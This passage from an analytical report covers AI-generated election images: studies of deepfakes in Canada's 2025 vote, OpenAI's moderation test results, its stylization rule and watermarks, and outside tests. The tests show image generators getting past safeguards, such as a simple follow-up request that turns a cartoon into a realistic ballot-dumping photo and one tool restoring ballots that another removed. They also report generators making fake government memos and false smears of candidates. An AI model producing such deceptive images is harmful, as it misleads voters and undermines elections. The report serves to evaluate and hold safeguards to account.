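Canada voted on 28 April 2025, less than five weeks after the change. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April. The researchers used a detection program to identify AI-generated pictures and a language model to sort them into categories such as defamatory, conspiratorial, benign and non-political.

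The program flagged 5.9% of the images. Livernoche and colleagues call all of these "deepfakes", although they include cartoons, memes and simple logo edits, many of which would not mislead anyone about a real person. Benign and non-political pictures made up 49.4% of the total, slightly under half, although the researchers report "most".

Livernoche and colleagues found that harmful pictures drew only about 0.1% of all views on X, while AI-generated pictures of every kind drew about 0.5%. The accounts that posted the most of them generally had modest followings. Realistic fabricated images were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories, so a few fakes could have had a much larger audience than the low overall share suggests.

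In a check on 163 fakes and 1,057 real images, the detection program missed about 22% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of AI-generated images would be about 6.6%, and roughly one flagged image in eight would be real. The effect on the 0.12% figure is harder to estimate, but the true figure would be higher if the most realistic fakes were both harder to detect and more widely viewed.

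The study's results are reassuring about the reach of harmful AI images on X in one election week, but they don't show which tool made the images. The program only sorts images into real and AI-generated, so a fake photo of a party leader could have come from ChatGPT, Grok or a model running on someone's own computer. The researchers also collected no comparable data from before 25 March, so they could not measure whether OpenAI's change had increased the number of fakes.

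## Images of candidates in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026, with control of Congress at stake, were the first nationwide US election after OpenAI dropped its block on images of public figures. ChatGPT's images had become more realistic by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) warned that "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, including political ones.

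OpenAI said that such images break its usage policies. But the system card did not bring back the old block, so the company's automatic checks still had to separate acceptable pictures of politicians from deepfakes. The reference to places and events also extended the concern beyond candidates, since a fake photo of an unknown person dumping ballots can mislead voters too.

### OpenAI's test of Images 2.0

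OpenAI checked both the request and the finished image, as it had in March 2025. The main new feature was a thinking mode, in which ChatGPT could search the web, reason about the request and make several images from one prompt.

OpenAI tested this mode and the faster instant mode with prompts written to produce forbidden images. A model graded each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. It then counted how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught.

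| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the check on the image | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The checks missed a larger share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, but there were fewer to catch, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. The images left for the checks to catch were probably mostly difficult cases. Forbidden images that got through made up 0.9% of all images generated in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Ordinary users' requests should produce fewer, since OpenAI designed these prompts to cause trouble.

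The results provide little information about elections, because OpenAI published only combined totals for all its categories, including violence and sexual content. If 5% of the 685 forbidden pictures in instant mode (about 34) were political, for example, the 27 that the checks missed could include most of those or none. OpenAI also gave no figure for over-refusal, which it had measured for GPT-4o image generation, so the system card doesn't show how often the checks blocked harmless pictures of politicians.

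OpenAI released a newer model on 8 September, eight weeks before the vote (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), so the April results may not describe the generator people were using by the end of the campaign.

### The rules for campaigns

OpenAI set out its rules for the year's elections in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), a post published in May and updated on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. OpenAI prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and specified in the October update that this included images and video. Campaigns could still use ChatGPT for work that people directed, such as internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI also refused to run political ads on its platform.

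Neither rule stops someone from making a picture of a candidate. The advertising rule covers only ads on OpenAI's own platform, not pictures that a user makes with ChatGPT and publishes elsewhere. The campaign messaging rule depends on scale, and OpenAI's post does not specify how many pictures count as "scaled". A single request for a flattering portrait of a senator does not show whether it is a supporter's joke or the first of a thousand variations, so OpenAI would have to notice the pattern across many requests. It said that it had teams looking for such patterns and could restrict or end a user's access.

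OpenAI again endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which had been reintroduced in the Senate after the earlier bill died. The company's own policies were now closer to the bill than they had been in 2024, because they too mainly targeted deception.

### Watermarks and the checking tool

In May OpenAI also announced that it would add SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Unlike the C2PA data that OpenAI already attached, the watermark can survive a screenshot. OpenAI kept the C2PA data because it can hold more information about an image's origin.

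The company also previewed a public website that checks an image for both kinds of mark. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI planned to decide who could use its detection program. The website checks only for signs that OpenAI's tools made an image, so a picture without them could still be a fake from another company's generator.

Some voters will presumably ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center, reports that this method worked poorly in 2026. A new California law required AI-generated images to include digital labels, but most chatbots did not look for them.

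The marks could reach more people if social media companies used them, and OpenAI offered to work with companies that wanted to consider them when recommending posts. Meta's election plan includes labeling AI-made material it detects through C2PA and other signals, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The same article describes a review of six large platforms by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. The institute found that platforms had shifted some election oversight from professional staff to automated systems and users, and disclosed little about how their AI features work. Outsiders would therefore struggle to learn how often a picture's watermark leads to a warning that voters see.

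### Cartoons instead of photographs

The October update introduced stylization, which means that ChatGPT is supposed to return a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic picture when a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an imagined scene for evidence of a real event, while still allowing social commentary. Using a cartoon to interfere with an election or discourage people from voting would still break OpenAI's policies.

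This rule depends on what happens in the picture, regardless of whether a candidate appears. A request for a photo of strangers stuffing a ballot box should produce a cartoon. The rule as written does not cover a request for a photo of a candidate drunk at a party, although OpenAI's general policies against deception might lead to a refusal.

The 2024 safeguards had almost the opposite strengths, protecting candidates well but doing little to prevent misleading voting scenes. Stylization addressed that weakness but did not restore the protection OpenAI had removed in March 2025, when it left candidates only the opt-out.

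Voting scenes were a reasonable concern. EconoTimes reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, had identified 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, 14 of which alleged election fraud. The tally covers false claims whether or not they were made with AI. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials also increasingly faced threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it related to AI.

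Like the prompt rewriting that OpenAI used for DALL·E 3, stylization gives the user a picture that is not quite the one requested. Prompt rewriting removed the politician and could leave the rest of a realistic scene intact, whereas stylization keeps the scene but drops the realism. Users can also see at once that ChatGPT has returned a cartoon, while the older system was meant to replace names without telling them.

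### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026, as part of a study that ran from February to August, and repeated the tests in October. In the spring, all six produced convincing false material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples from different tools: a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a fake government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. These examples involve voting and official documents, so they show little about how the generators handled candidates.

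ChatGPT produced realistic fakes "occasionally" in the spring, a description too vague to convert into a failure rate. One version declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered to make one with a watermark identifying it as fictional. That version then refused to remove the watermark, while the fast version removed it when asked.

By October, ChatGPT consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. The fast version drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused to make it. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Google's Gemini and Meta AI had become easier to misuse. Gemini made more realistic pictures and no longer added a visible watermark, while Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

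OpenAI began stylizing images after the spring tests and before the October tests. Ahmed and Doyle published their results on 22 October, two days after OpenAI announced the change, so either OpenAI had started stylizing images before the announcement or the researchers tested ChatGPT in those two days. The new rule is the most likely explanation for the cartoons, because it calls for them, although OpenAI had also released Images 2.5 since the spring, and a new model can behave differently for many reasons.

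The researchers also found that some refusals were partial. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the image service Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The researchers then gave that picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back, showing that one company's tool can undo another's safeguards. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a substitution that anyone can reverse.

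### Two reporters try stylization

After the October update, journalists at CNET and Gizmodo tested the new safeguard and got different results. CNET's reporter asked for an image of immigration agents at a polling place and received a cartoon, but ChatGPT refused to make a photorealistic version.

Mike Pearl of Gizmodo asked ChatGPT for a security-camera picture of someone throwing away ballots outside a polling place in Duluth, Minnesota. ChatGPT again returned a cartoon at first, but this time a simple follow-up request produced a photorealistic version. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (27 October 2026), Pearl wrote that the result looked a bit staged. It was still plausible enough that Pearl added a watermark before using it to illustrate the article.

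These are single attempts with different scenes, so they cannot show how often stylization fails. One prompt is also weak evidence about Gemini, which refused Pearl's same request outright although the Brennan Center had just found that it made convincing fakes easier to create. But Pearl succeeded on a first try without special skill, which suggests that the safeguard was inconsistent. This also complicates the Brennan Center's favorable result, because a tester who stopped at the first picture would have recorded a success.

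Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, told CNET that the company wanted to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and add a "layer of friction" for bad actors. A safeguard can achieve this modest aim without stopping everyone. Pearl thought OpenAI's safeguard added fairly little friction. Gizmodo contacted OpenAI the night before publishing the article and had received no reply by publication.

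### NewsGuard's test of candidate images

NewsGuard asked OpenAI's image generator for fake, disparaging pictures of people running in the midterms. The headline of its report, *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), says the "new" generator produced images conveying false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. This was probably Images 2.5, then OpenAI's newest model, because NewsGuard last modified the French page on 28 October and Images 2.6 came out on 4 November.

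It is unclear whether the test took place before or after OpenAI announced stylization on 20 October. The timing probably matters less than it does for the Brennan Center's tests, because many smears of candidates don't involve election interference or discouraging voters. A generator could follow the stylization rule and still produce a realistic fake photo of a candidate in an embarrassing situation.

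The precision of the 80% figure depends on the number of requests. Eight failures in ten requests would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 44% and 97% for requests of that kind. With 80 failures in 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Either way, the figure would not measure how often ordinary users ask for such pictures.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells services related to misinformation, including risk briefings and products for AI companies, and alarming results could help it find customers. That is a reason to examine its method closely, but it doesn't make the result wrong.

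NewsGuard's test differs too much from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of February 2024, in which ChatGPT had no failures on candidates, for the change to 80% to be meaningful. NewsGuard used different prompts and a later model, and it counted pictures that conveyed false claims, whereas the center counted only those its researchers found both realistic and potentially misleading. The overall failure rate of 41% in the center's *Fake Image Factories* is even less suitable for comparison, since it combines four companies' tools and includes voting scenes.

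The results are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. OpenAI had removed the rule that probably accounted for most of ChatGPT's success in refusing to generate images of candidates in 2024, and the gap between the two results is so large that differences in method are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Counting requests and tracing images

OpenAI's election post, as updated on 20 October, gives no number of refused or stylized images. A count of refusals would not be comparable to the 250,000 rejections of 2024, because ChatGPT was now supposed to draw harmless pictures of candidates. The refused requests would be fewer and probably more harmful. The count would also leave out voting scenes that ChatGPT turned into cartoons, unless OpenAI counted those separately.

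Any new count of refusals would also need to be compared with the total number of images made, because even a large increase could reflect only heavier use. OpenAI said in September that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its API. At that rate, 250,000 requests in a month would be about one for every 50,000 images. By 4 November, the day after the vote, the number had risen to 4 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

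In October, before the vote, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in outlets around the world under the names of seven invented reporters. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the articles. This shows that OpenAI was looking for political deception, but it is not evidence about fake pictures of candidates.

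Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, reported on attack ads with AI-made images of defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. It is hard to tell from an ad's appearance whether its images came from ChatGPT, because several companies' generators can produce similar scenes. Confirming it would require an admission from the ad's maker, or a copy in which OpenAI's checking tool could still find a SynthID watermark or C2PA data.
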